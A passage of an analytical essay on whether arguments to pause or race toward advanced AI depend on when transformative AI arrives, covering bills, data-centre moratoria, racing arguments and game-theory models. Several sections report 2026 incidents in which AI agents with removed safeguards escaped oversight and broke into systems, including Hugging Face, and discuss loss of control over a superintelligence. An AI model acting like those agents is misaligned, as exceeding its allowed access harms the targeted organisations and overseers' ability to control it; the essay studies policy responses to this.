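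Signatories disagree about how drastic the statement is. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. A sceptic could sign on either reading, because a company loses nothing by giving up a machine it cannot build. But if enforcing the ban means inspecting everybody's computers, it becomes a serious burden, and a sceptic has good reason to ask how near the danger is.

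Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, announced a bill on 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Sanders cited that summer's break-ins, saying that companies "are losing control of the technology they are developing". OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover what its agents were doing. This argument for a pause doesn't depend on either premise about transformative AI, because the agents that escaped already existed.

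Whether the permanent ban needs superintelligence to be possible depends on how the word is defined. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That is closer to the usual definition of AGI, and a prosecutor could argue that the best models of late 2026 already meet it. The ban might therefore take effect immediately, however distant real superintelligence is, and might threaten people with up to 20 years in prison for developing useful and fairly safe systems.

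### Data-centre moratoria

Most campaigns against data centres do not depend on any view about superintelligence. Objections to a data centre's use of cooling water, for example, apply whatever its models are used for. Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) reported that at least 44 municipalities would vote in November on measures such as bans, moratoria and limits on energy and water use. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 47 decisions by 13 November, of which 46 favoured limiting data centres. In Clarksville, Arkansas, residents collected 425 signatures for each of two referendums on bonds worth up to $55 billion in total.

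Scepticism about AI can even strengthen a town's case, because if the boom collapses, the town may be left with an empty building and power lines nobody needs.

In March 2026, Sanders also proposed a national moratorium. His office's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, workers and the centres themselves. Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the bill's sponsors wanted to allow time for strong federal rules.

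The bill's opening findings rely heavily on the industry's own forecasts. They cite Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who said that AI would fully automate most white-collar work "within the next 12 to 18 months", and Bill Gates, who predicted that humans "won't be needed for most things". This is criti-hype in nearly its original sense, because a critic of the companies is asking Congress to include their boldest predictions in a law.

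But the conditions for lifting the moratorium mostly do not depend on those predictions. New data centres would not be allowed to raise consumers' electricity bills, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the people living nearby would have to be able to refuse them. By including the forecasts, Sanders makes the bill easier to attack. Suleyman's deadline passes in 2027, and if most office workers still have jobs then, the companies will be able to mock the bill without addressing electricity costs.

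O'Neill and colleagues make a broader environmental argument for capping the total resources that people use, and it does not depend on AGI. When a technology becomes more efficient, people often use so much more of it that they save nothing, which economists call the rebound effect. If a new chip does twice as much work with the same electricity, a company may run three times as many models. O'Neill and colleagues expect the damage to be much worse if AGI causes explosive economic growth.

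People who fear extinction and people who oppose data centres can want the same moratorium but have little to do with each other. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, describes asking about this at a talk by Paris Marx, where the audience laughed at the question. Wennerberg contrasts the AI Futures Project with the conservative writer Gregory Conti. The project's preferred plan is to slow down and build superintelligence around 2040, once people know how to align it. Conti wants society to give up AI altogether, as it has given up cloning humans. A person can hold Conti's view without expecting AI to become more powerful than it is now.

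### Newport's case for stopping one kind of agent

The day after Coxon resigned, Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, proposed a much narrower stop. He explained that an AI agent is an ordinary computer program which repeats three steps:

1. It describes its goal and situation to a language model and asks what to do next.
2. It carries out whatever the model suggests.
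3. It records what happened and starts again.

Newport does not object to the coding agents that millions of programmers use. OpenAI had examined tens of millions of records of such agents at work and found no serious incidents. Newport objects to agents that combine four properties, as he thinks the ones behind the summer's break-ins did: they have hacking tools, their language model has lost the safeguards that would make it refuse dangerous requests, few or no checks limit what they do, and they run unwatched for a long time, sometimes for days.

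Newport wants companies to "stop racing to amplify this very specific type of particularly unstable system", even though he does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He argues that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". He therefore agrees with pause advocates that companies should stop some of their work now, but he rejects the belief that many of those advocates consider most important.

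Newport's proposal has two weaknesses. First, he says the companies could stop this work with essentially no effect on their expected revenue. That may be true of agents with all four properties, but customers pay for long unsupervised runs, and Anthropic's plan to have AI improve AI depends on them. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test. Companies remove safeguards in such tests to find out the worst a model can do, and a complete stop would leave them knowing less about their own products. Allowing the tests only with human supervision and on properly isolated computers would avoid much of this problem and still address Newport's complaint.

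### Arguments for racing

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, has made at least three arguments about the race. The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported the most urgent one, from a talk in November 2024. Schmidt said that AGI could work as "AI scientists", which would give the first country to build it a profound advantage. "Even small differences, like a few months, can get amplified," he said. On this argument, the leading country would pull further ahead because its AI scientists would help design better ones.

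This argument needs AGI to be near. If AGI were fifty years away, the lead could change hands many times before it mattered, so a three-month lead in 2024 would be worth very little. The following April, Schmidt predicted AGI within three to five years, according to Goldman's *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (2025).

In March 2025 he used much the same belief, that superintelligence is near and would be decisive, to argue against one kind of race. With Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI data company Scale AI, and the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, he opposed a government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Fortune (2025) quotes their warning that such a programme risks "prompting hostile countermeasures and escalating tensions". If China expects superintelligence to give America permanent dominance, it has a strong reason to sabotage the project before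 it succeeds.

That August, Schmidt and Selina Xu published an article in the New York Times urging Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they argued that the pursuit of AGI is "distracting companies from developing practical AI applications", while China applies AI throughout its society. America could fall behind China in applying AI even if AGI were impossible.

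CSET's researchers agree that American companies have too narrow a focus, but they think the article overlooked half of what China is doing. They say China also funds several routes to AGI, including "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world. Its scientists see no conflict between building useful robots and pursuing AGI, because AGI might emerge from the robots' experience. CSET wants America to put national resources behind more approaches too. Criticism of the obsession with AGI can thus be used to argue for racing toward it by more routes.

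Schmidt still considered AGI important after his article, writing in *How the U.S. Can Lead*, a December essay for Time, that it "could shift the global balance of power" (Schmidt, 2025). In an interview that The Singju Post transcribed, he said that the science for fully human-like agents did not exist yet. These statements are compatible, since a country can pursue wide adoption now and AGI later. If he were persuaded that AGI was distant, he would still have a reason to compete, but no longer a reason to care about a difference of a few months.

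In an August 2025 post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), David Sacks combined scepticism about AGI with a call to win the AI race. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote, because they had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the others behind, but companies kept overtaking one another. He thought that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself", and that competition among five American companies "helps America win the AI race". His evidence showed only that no runaway model had appeared by then, and he allowed that this could change.

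Sacks's argument for racing does not need transformative AI. The post is about better products, customers who want cheaper open models, and opportunities for startups, which matter in any competitive industry. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could make America lose the race, but a race of this kind is less urgent than that sounds. A company that falls a year behind in an ordinary market loses money but can catch up. That risk justifies avoiding pointless rules, but it doesn't do much to justify refusing a safety rule that works. To argue that America must avoid any delay, Sacks would need something like Schmidt's claim about AI scientists, which depends on the AGI that Sacks called overhyped.

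The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers: How Diffusion Shapes Economic Competition* (2024) that countries can gain from a technology by spreading it through their economies, even if they weren't first to invent it. He draws on the history of the industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States rose faster because it spread machine tools and new manufacturing methods through many industries. A century later Japan led in parts of the electronics industry, while the United States spread computing more widely and stayed ahead. Ding concludes that a country should train large numbers of ordinary engineers to use a new technology and worry less about who has the best laboratory.

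The technologies in Ding's three historical cases took decades to transform economies, so his theory suits an AI that becomes transformative slowly. A country would also gain, on a smaller scale, from adopting an AI that was useful but not transformative. None of the technologies Ding studied could do research on its own successor, so his theory is weakest for an AI that can, which is the case where Schmidt's 2024 claim is strongest.

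Accelerationists have a different reason for speed, which is that delay would let people die who could have been saved. Nick Bostrom makes this argument carefully in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a safe superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He concludes that "our individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence is developed reasonably soon".

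In Bostrom's argument, "soon" means within a lifetime, because he considers only people alive now and assumes they have about 40 years left on average. Bringing superintelligence forward from 2150 to 2145 would save almost none of them, but bringing it forward from 2050 to 2045 could save hundreds of millions. His argument therefore works with dates much later than Schmidt's or Coxon's. Under many of the assumptions he tries, Bostrom would move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before putting it fully to use.

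Andreessen's claim that delay is a form of murder also applies to less advanced technology. His examples include car crashes. If an existing driving system prevents crashes, a rule that keeps it off the road for a year leads to avoidable deaths, whether or not superintelligence is near. The effective accelerationism movement goes further. O'Neill and colleagues list "everything good comes from growth" among its main arguments. On that view, people should speed up AI for the same reason they should speed up any profitable technology.

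The urgency to race can also rest on a mistaken belief about a rival. Szilard's 1939 letter, which Albert Einstein signed, warned that Germany might be working on a bomb and helped start the American programme. Germany never came close to building one, but the Americans had a reason to hurry as long as they believed it might be close. Yudkowsky and Soares chose Szilard as a model for giving a warning without a date, but his warning also helped start a race.

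### The arguments sorted

In the table, a blank means that the argument does not need the premise.

| Argument | Needs transformative AI to be possible | Needs it to be near | Needs neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **For pausing or banning** | | | |
| Pause training for six months (2023 letter) | Yes | Yes | |
| Ban superintelligence because it would kill everyone (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Yes | Only that nobody can rule it out | |
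| Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public agrees (2025 statement) | Yes | | |
| Pause advanced AI because agents have already escaped | | | Yes |
| Stop building data centres because AI will soon replace most workers | Yes | Yes | |
| Stop building data centres because of power, water and local jobs | | | Yes |
| Stop one kind of unsupervised agent | | | Yes |
| **For racing or speeding up** | | | |
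| A lead of a few months could be decisive (Schmidt, 2024) | Yes | Yes | |
| Build practical AI instead of fixating on AGI (Schmidt and Xu, 2025) | | | Yes |
| Win the market for AI (Sacks) | | | Yes |
| Gain national advantage through wide adoption (Ding) | | | Yes |
| Delay costs lives that superintelligence would save | Yes | Within a lifetime | |
| Delay costs lives that ordinary AI would save | | | Yes |

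The arguments in the last column are easier to defend, but they usually justify only smaller measures. High electricity bills are a good reason for a town to refuse a data centre, but not for a worldwide treaty against AI research. Market share may justify subsidising chip factories, but hardly a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Why the date does not settle when to act

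A distant danger can justify acting early if the protection takes a long time to build. In 1974 two chemists warned that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to restrict those gases thirteen years later, in the Montreal Protocol. If a treaty on superintelligence took as long and the danger were expected in 2040, governments would have to start in 2027. Alignment research might take longer, and no one can predict when discoveries will come. Since the arrival date of superintelligence is uncertain, a cautious government would count back from an early estimate instead of the most likely one.

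Some options also disappear with time. Governments can watch a few enormous data centres more easily than thousands of small ones, so a country that might want to limit AI in 2040 has a reason to keep track of advanced chips now.

Acting early also has risks, because people may prepare for a different kind of AI from the one that gets built. Safety researchers who studied hypothetical superintelligences in 2005 could not test their ideas on language models like today's, which did not yet exist. A treaty could similarly ban a method that engineers later abandon and overlook the one they adopt. If the danger is distant, the best early measures are inexpensive or easy to change, such as research, negotiations and rules for reporting incidents. Stopping all frontier training is neither, so it needs stronger evidence that the danger is close.

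A danger can also be too near to justify a pause. If superintelligence were eight months away, a treaty that took thirteen years to negotiate would be useless. The Sanders–Casar bill deals with part of this problem by pausing development first and setting up the agency afterwards, but Congress would still have to pass it in time. As the danger gets closer, fewer measures remain useful beyond those a government or company can take within weeks, such as halting a particular training run.

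A pause also has to be enforceable. In the interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Schmidt said that AI was "not stoppable or controllable by any government". If he is right, a pause in one country would mostly change who finishes first. To address this, Sanders's March bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws. But Schmidt said in 2024 that Chinese firms appeared to have assembled enough chips despite American controls. A coordinated slowdown is another possibility. According to the bill's findings, Hassabis and Amodei both said in 2026 that they would support slowing down if others did too. Whether a pause would work therefore depends heavily on whether governments can check what their rivals are doing.

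Even an enforceable pause has to give people time to do something useful. Bostrom warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and in his model waiting adds little safety if alignment research is hardly advancing. Anyone who proposes a pause because they think the danger is near should be able to say what researchers would finish during it.

### What the normal-technology view recommends

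Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should neither pause AI nor race towards AGI. In their 2025 essay, they recommend resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, whatever form it takes. They chose this goal because experts disagree deeply about the future of AI, which makes it too risky to adopt a policy that would be excellent in one future but disastrous in another.

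Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the protection outside the AI model. A model that writes an email cannot distinguish a marketing department from a fraudster, because the text may be identical. The email provider can see that the same message has gone to ten thousand strangers, so they would put the main defence against fraud with the provider. They would also help defenders use AI, for example by having software companies use it to search their own code for flaws before attackers do.

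Other measures would help governments learn what is happening, including requirements to report incidents, protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical experts in government. A reporting rule would not have stopped OpenAI's agents in July 2026, but other companies could have learned sooner what to look for. For the agents themselves, Narayanan and Kapoor favour established engineering practices, such as giving a program access only to what its task requires. The agents that worry Newport have almost no such limits on their access.

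In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in a few trusted hands through licences and limits on open models. They expect this policy to become harder to enforce as capable models become cheaper to build. They also argue that it would concentrate power, and that if everyone relied on the same few models, a single flaw could affect them all. They would rather have several regulators and many competing developers.

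They agree with much of Ding's argument about the race. Since they expect adoption to be the slow stage, they want governments to help people and institutions use AI well, through training and careful use in public services. This would benefit a country whether or not it was competing with China, and it gives nobody a reason to release a model before it is ready.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice looks much better if superintelligence is distant than if it is near. They acknowledge that some of their measures, including open models and more competition, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, governments that followed this advice would have spread the technology just as it became most dangerous. But many of Narayanan and Kapoor's other recommendations, such as incident reports, whistleblower protection and better software security,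 would also help a government that later decided to pause. Pause advocates and sceptics could both support those measures without first agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive.

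## Whether the two kinds of urgency stand or fall together

A government that learned transformative AI was fifty years away would lose some of its reasons to pause and some of its reasons to race. Bender and Hanna call doom and boosterism two sides of one coin, which implies that the two cases would fail together. But an arrival date that undermines one case may not undermine the other, and a forecast that AI is near can strengthen one while weakening the other.

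### A small model

The following illustrative model uses invented figures. A government can act now or wait for clearer signs. Waiting does little damage if the government can still act in time later, so the key quantity is p, the chance that transformative AI arrives before a postponed decision could take effect. The nearer transformative AI is, the higher p is.

Pausing now is better than waiting if

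p × d × L + h > c

Here L is the loss in a catastrophe, d is how much the pause lowers the chance of one, h is the value of the present harms it prevents, and c is its cost. Racing now is better than waiting if

p × (g − e × L) + a > k

In this condition, g is the gain from being first, e is the extra chance of catastrophe from haste, and k is the cost of racing. The letter a stands for ordinary advantages, such as exports, that a country gets even if AI never becomes transformative.

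Let p be the probability that transformative AI is near. Suppose that, if it is near, a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and a pause would make one five percentage points less likely. Suppose also that being first would be worth 30 units, but racing would make a catastrophe one percentage point more likely. Whether or not AI is near, pausing loses 2 units and racing loses 1. Leaving out present harms and ordinary advantages for now, pausing is worthwhile if 50p is more than 2, so p must be above 4%. Racing is worthwhile if 20p is more than 1, so p must be above 5%. At 4.5% only the pause is worthwhile, and at 30% both are.

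The table changes one figure at a time.

| Assumption | Pausing pays if p is above | Racing pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 4% | 5% |
| The pause also prevents present harms worth 3 (h = 3) | Pays even at 0% | 5% |
| Racing also brings ordinary advantages worth 2 (a = 2) | 4% | Pays even at 0% |
| Haste adds three points of risk (e = 0.03) | 4% | Never pays |
| The pause lowers risk by only half a point (d = 0.005) | 40% | 5% |
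| A catastrophe costs ten times as much (L = 10,000) | 0.4% | Never pays |
| A catastrophe costs a tenth as much (L = 100) | 40% | 3.4% |

The nearness of transformative AI makes a decision urgent, but doesn't determine which decision is right. If haste adds three percentage points of risk, the expected loss cancels the gain from being first, so racing isn't worthwhile however near the technology is. A pause that hardly makes anyone safer isn't worthwhile either, even at 30%.

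The nearness of transformative AI can also be a reason not to race. Suppose haste adds five points of risk and the ordinary advantages are worth 2. Racing is then worthwhile only if p is below 5%. A government that accepts these figures should compete hard for AI exports while transformative AI is distant, and stop as it gets close.

The decision to negotiate a treaty and the decision to race can depend on different probabilities. A treaty may take thirteen years, as the ozone treaty did, while a government can order more chips within months. Someone who thinks transformative AI is unlikely in the next two years but quite possible in the next thirteen could have good reason to start negotiating now and no reason yet to race.

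A weakness of this arithmetic is that anyone can make L so large that a tiny chance justifies almost any pause. But the pause also has to lower the risk, and if nobody can explain how it would, d may be close to zero.

### What people say in public

There is a strong case that the two kinds of urgency fall together in public debate. If present harms and ordinary advantages are left out and p is 1%, the pause gives up 2 for an expected gain of 0.5, and racing gives up 1 for an expected gain of 0.2, so neither is justified. Most public calls for urgency leave out those harms and advantages, or at least put a date first, as Coxon did. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord, wrote that both Silicon Valley and the public "can't get enough of" AGI timelines.

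People who want to race rely on dates too. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, find four assumptions behind the usual argument for a race:

- It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls AGI first can dominate everyone else.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is.
- Somebody else is racing, or probably will.

Advocates of faster AI development support the claim that transformative AI is near with forecasts from company leaders. Dario Amodei wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could come "as early as 2026", and Demis Hassabis put human-level AI three to five years away. Pause advocates quote mostly the same people. If people stopped trusting these leaders' forecasts, both campaigns would lose much of their audience at once.

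That is a fact about persuasion, though, and the underlying arguments can survive on weaker forecasts. With the original figures, the case for pausing fails only for someone who is more than 96% sure that AI won't arrive too soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Someone with that forecast could hardly be 96% sure about the next thirteen years. But a less effective pause would be justified only if the chance of early arrival were much higher, so the survey doesn't settle the matter.

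Some public urgency about AI is not tied to any date. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a voter could accept while thinking only of better factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would not call competition of that kind a race to AGI. They argue that a race needs a finishing line, and that there is no GDP race because a country that falls behind can catch up.

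### When nearness favours restraint

At 30%, pausing and racing each have a net benefit in the model, but a government can't do both. The net benefit is 13 units for pausing and 5 for racing, so the government should pause, assuming the pause works. If a rival carries on, the pause might lower the risk by half a point instead of five, and racing would then be the better choice. The decision therefore depends on what the rival does, which is a question for game theory.

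*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, includes the date of AGI's arrival directly in its model. Two countries choose in each round between steady and accelerated development. Accelerating makes a country more likely to be first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer a loss when AGI arrives. In every round without AGI, they earn ordinary returns on their investment.

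Suppose a country's rival is holding steady. Accelerating would earn the country 1 extra unit of ordinary returns in each round without AGI, but if AGI arrived, the country's share of the danger would exceed its gain from haste by 5 units. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in a round, the expected extra danger is 0.25 and the expected extra returns are 0.95, so the country accelerates. If AGI is nearer and the chance is 30%, the danger is 1.5 and the returns are 0.7, so the country holds steady.

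A nearer date can also break up cooperation that ordinary profits had supported, if the gain from being first outweighs the shared danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries judge the risks and rewards alike, which the United States and China may not. In every version of their game, a country wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly found that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

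### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) go further in *The Manhattan Trap*, arguing that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. They grant that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

The first consequence is that China attacks an American project before it succeeds, as Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks warned. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then there is no rival to race against. America might hide the project, but it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Or China might expect to win, but then the race is close and America has no lead that would give it time to work on safety.

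The next is loss of control. Rivals would have time to catch up with a gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage requires a very fast one. That leaves researchers little time to find out whether their methods of control still work. A machine able to overwhelm every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. In the small model, g, the gain from being first, and e, the risk added by haste, therefore tend to rise together. Doubling g from 30 to 60 makes racing no more attractive if e also rises from one point to four.

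The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that even a perfectly controlled AI system would give its owners as much power over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, two states that both hold back get 10 points each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0, and if both race they get 1 each. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival to hold back gives a state no reason to do the same.

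The conclusion here depends mostly on the payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman chose. They also give an example in which a rational state races. America thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds one. Inspections would change that decision only if they lowered the 20% to below 10%, and a later date for superintelligence would help only if it changed one of the two figures.

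Their argument doesn't apply to everyone who wants to race. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so someone who thinks control is easy can accept much of the paper and still want to go first. It also doesn't rule out seeking a general lead in technology, which they say need not include a race to superintelligence. They think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from civilian AI. That was easier to believe in 2024 than it is now, when the companies trying to build superintelligence sell each step towards it to the public.

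### How rivalry makes haste more dangerous

In the small model, the danger added by haste is a fixed number. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how it could depend on the competitors. Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, there is a 20% chance of disaster.

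The teams may also dislike one another. Their enmity ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The table gives the chance of disaster when a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Everyone knows everyone's skill |
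|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowing about rivals' progress. A leader who can see that a rival is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while one who knows nothing about rivals' progress has less reason to.

Armstrong and colleagues assume in their model that somebody will build a powerful AI, but they don't specify when. They also leave out the possibility of stopping, and they treat losing to a hated rival as at least as bad as a disaster. So their result explains why racing is dangerous if transformative AI is coming, but it doesn't show whether governments could agree to avoid the race.

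*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), has since modelled two rival firms' choice to stop. In the model, the danger comes from advancing the most advanced technology further, and firms keep their existing profits after they stop. When the danger is small compared with the profits from going further, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. When the danger is large, each prefers to stop only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately when the other has stopped, both stop at a definite point. If they find out slowly enough, there can be outcomes in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

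This is compatible with the earlier result because the firms are learning different things. There, knowing how skilled a rival is tempts a firm to cut corners. Here, a firm learns that its rival has stopped, so it can safely stop too. But when each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, getting this news faster can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control has to be before pausing is in a country's own interest. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all contest, their formulas give these results:

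- If a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each will pause if the other does.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

When the outcome of the contest is more uncertain, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues conclude that certainty about being able to build superintelligence encourages racing, and that doubt makes a pause easier. If so, sceptics who spread doubt may be helping the pause advocates they criticise. But the model assumes that one side always wins, and the uncertainty only affects how much a lead or a burst of speed helps. It therefore can't show what countries would do if they doubted that anyone could build superintelligence. Two of the paper's seven authors are also affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

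### Bostrom's calculation

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom reaches the result most favourable to speed, even though he accepts that the danger may be very great. He assumes that a safe superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. On that assumption, if the only choice is to launch now or never, launching gives people a longer expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

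This figure depends on valuing life in the year 3300 as highly as life next year. If people care 3% less about each successive year, which Bostrom treats as a medium rate, the limit under his formula is about 44%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33% even without discounting.

Bostrom also allows for waiting while researchers make AI safer. Waiting costs lives, because people go on dying of other causes. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now, m₁ the rate after a successful launch, and r the yearly rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Without discounting, it pays to wait until the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

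(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is best to stop waiting once the risk falls to about 19%. That takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50%, and about eight months from 20%. If research removes only 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, because waiting saves so few people that it is better to take the risk early.

So in one calculation, the same technology on the same date can justify launching at once or waiting for a decade, depending on the size of the danger and how quickly research reduces it. Bostrom would put the pause after AGI exists because he suspects that safety research will go fastest once people can test the finished system. He would usually keep the pause to some months or a few years. He also warns that pausing too early could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause when it would help.

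The launch date that suits one person may not suit another. An 85-year-old will probably not live through a ten-year delay and has little to lose from a risky launch, while a 20-year-old can wait for better odds. Bostrom expects old, sick and poor people to gain most from an early launch.

Bostrom's largest omission is future generations. He says in a preface that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising the risk to humanity's whole future, but set it aside to keep the paper from growing. Counting future generations would greatly increase the loss from extinction. In the small model, making that loss ten times as large cuts the threshold for pausing to 0.4% and makes racing a mistake at any date. Two people who agree on every forecast could therefore disagree completely about what to do if only one of them counts future generations.

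A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, predicted that others would quote the calculation to support acceleration even though it assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the calculation's narrow standpoint, all things considered, but that it might be part of a better view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom read the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he called "abhorrent". At 58, he has much to gain from a cure for ageing, but he is more worried that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

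### What can separate them

The best argument that the two kinds of urgency do not stand or fall together is that many discoveries would help one and hurt the other without changing the date of transformative AI. Evidence that agents escape more often when companies hurry would raise e, which weakens the case for racing and probably strengthens the case for a pause. Evidence that alignment research makes little progress without more advanced models would lower d, which weakens the case for a pause.

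Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show that believing AGI is near doesn't commit anyone to racing. For much of their paper they grant all four assumptions behind the race, including that one, and still argue that racing is against a country's interests because it makes war, misuse and loss of control more likely. Later they question whether the winner would dominate everyone and whether others are racing at all. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, America could lose one of its main reasons to hurry even if its forecast for AGI stayed the same.

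A country that expects AGI soon can also respond without speeding up or slowing down AI development. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prepare for whatever course AGI takes. It recommends making AI systems and the industries around them more resilient, and learning to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. If AGI were near, a country would have to start these preparations soon, but it wouldn't need to win the race or stop it.

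### The ethics critique if the premise is true

If transformative AI is a few years away, AI ethics scholars such as Gebru and Bender could no longer call warnings about extremely powerful machines a fantasy, and it would be much harder for them to call time spent on those machines a distraction. Most of their other complaints would still hold, and some would be more serious.

In 2023 Gebru and Bender warned that power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. A company can gain a worrying amount of power by selling a mediocre chatbot, but with a machine that can defeat armies it could overthrow its own government. Katzke and Futerman make much the same complaint as Gebru and Bender, though they assume that superintelligence is possible. They point out that a race would require developers to work quickly and in secret, so the public could not influence the result. An American victory might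 then destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. They want such a machine to be able to refuse an unlawful order, as a soldier should, and think that making this possible is a problem for political philosophers as well as engineers.

A pause could concentrate power too. Bostrom warns that if it exempted national security, AI work might move into the military, with less openness and less democratic oversight. Enforcing a worldwide ban might also require a dangerously strong authority. So the question of who controls AI, which AI ethics scholars have pressed for years, arises whether or not a government pauses AI development.

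The demand for accountability also becomes more pressing, because a company that risks everyone's lives has more to answer for than one that releases a biased product. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives an economic version of this point. In its model, two competitors deploy AGI too early because each counts the ruin it would suffer but not the equal ruin of the other. The incentive to deploy too early disappears if they agree in advance to share enough of the prize. Ethics scholars might want companies to share their gains for fairness, but in this model sharing also makes disaster less likely. The agreement would have to be binding, because the winner would gain by breaking it.

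Present harms would also continue. They don't depend on p, so h is a separate term in the model. At a p of 30%, the case for pausing is already worth 15, and present harms worth 3 would add a fifth to it. They would therefore no longer be the main reason to pause, but they would still be a good reason for laws on disclosure and liability.

Bostrom's paper contains a harder challenge for people who want to put the worst-off first. If poor and sick people would gain most from superintelligence, giving them priority is a reason to build it sooner, and ethics scholars who oppose the race would be working against the people they want to defend. This assumes that poor and sick people would receive the cures. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others and that participants in the launch might profit disproportionately, but he sets such questions aside.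 If the owners of the superintelligence kept the benefits for themselves, poor people in other countries would have faced the same risk of extinction as the owners without gaining anything.
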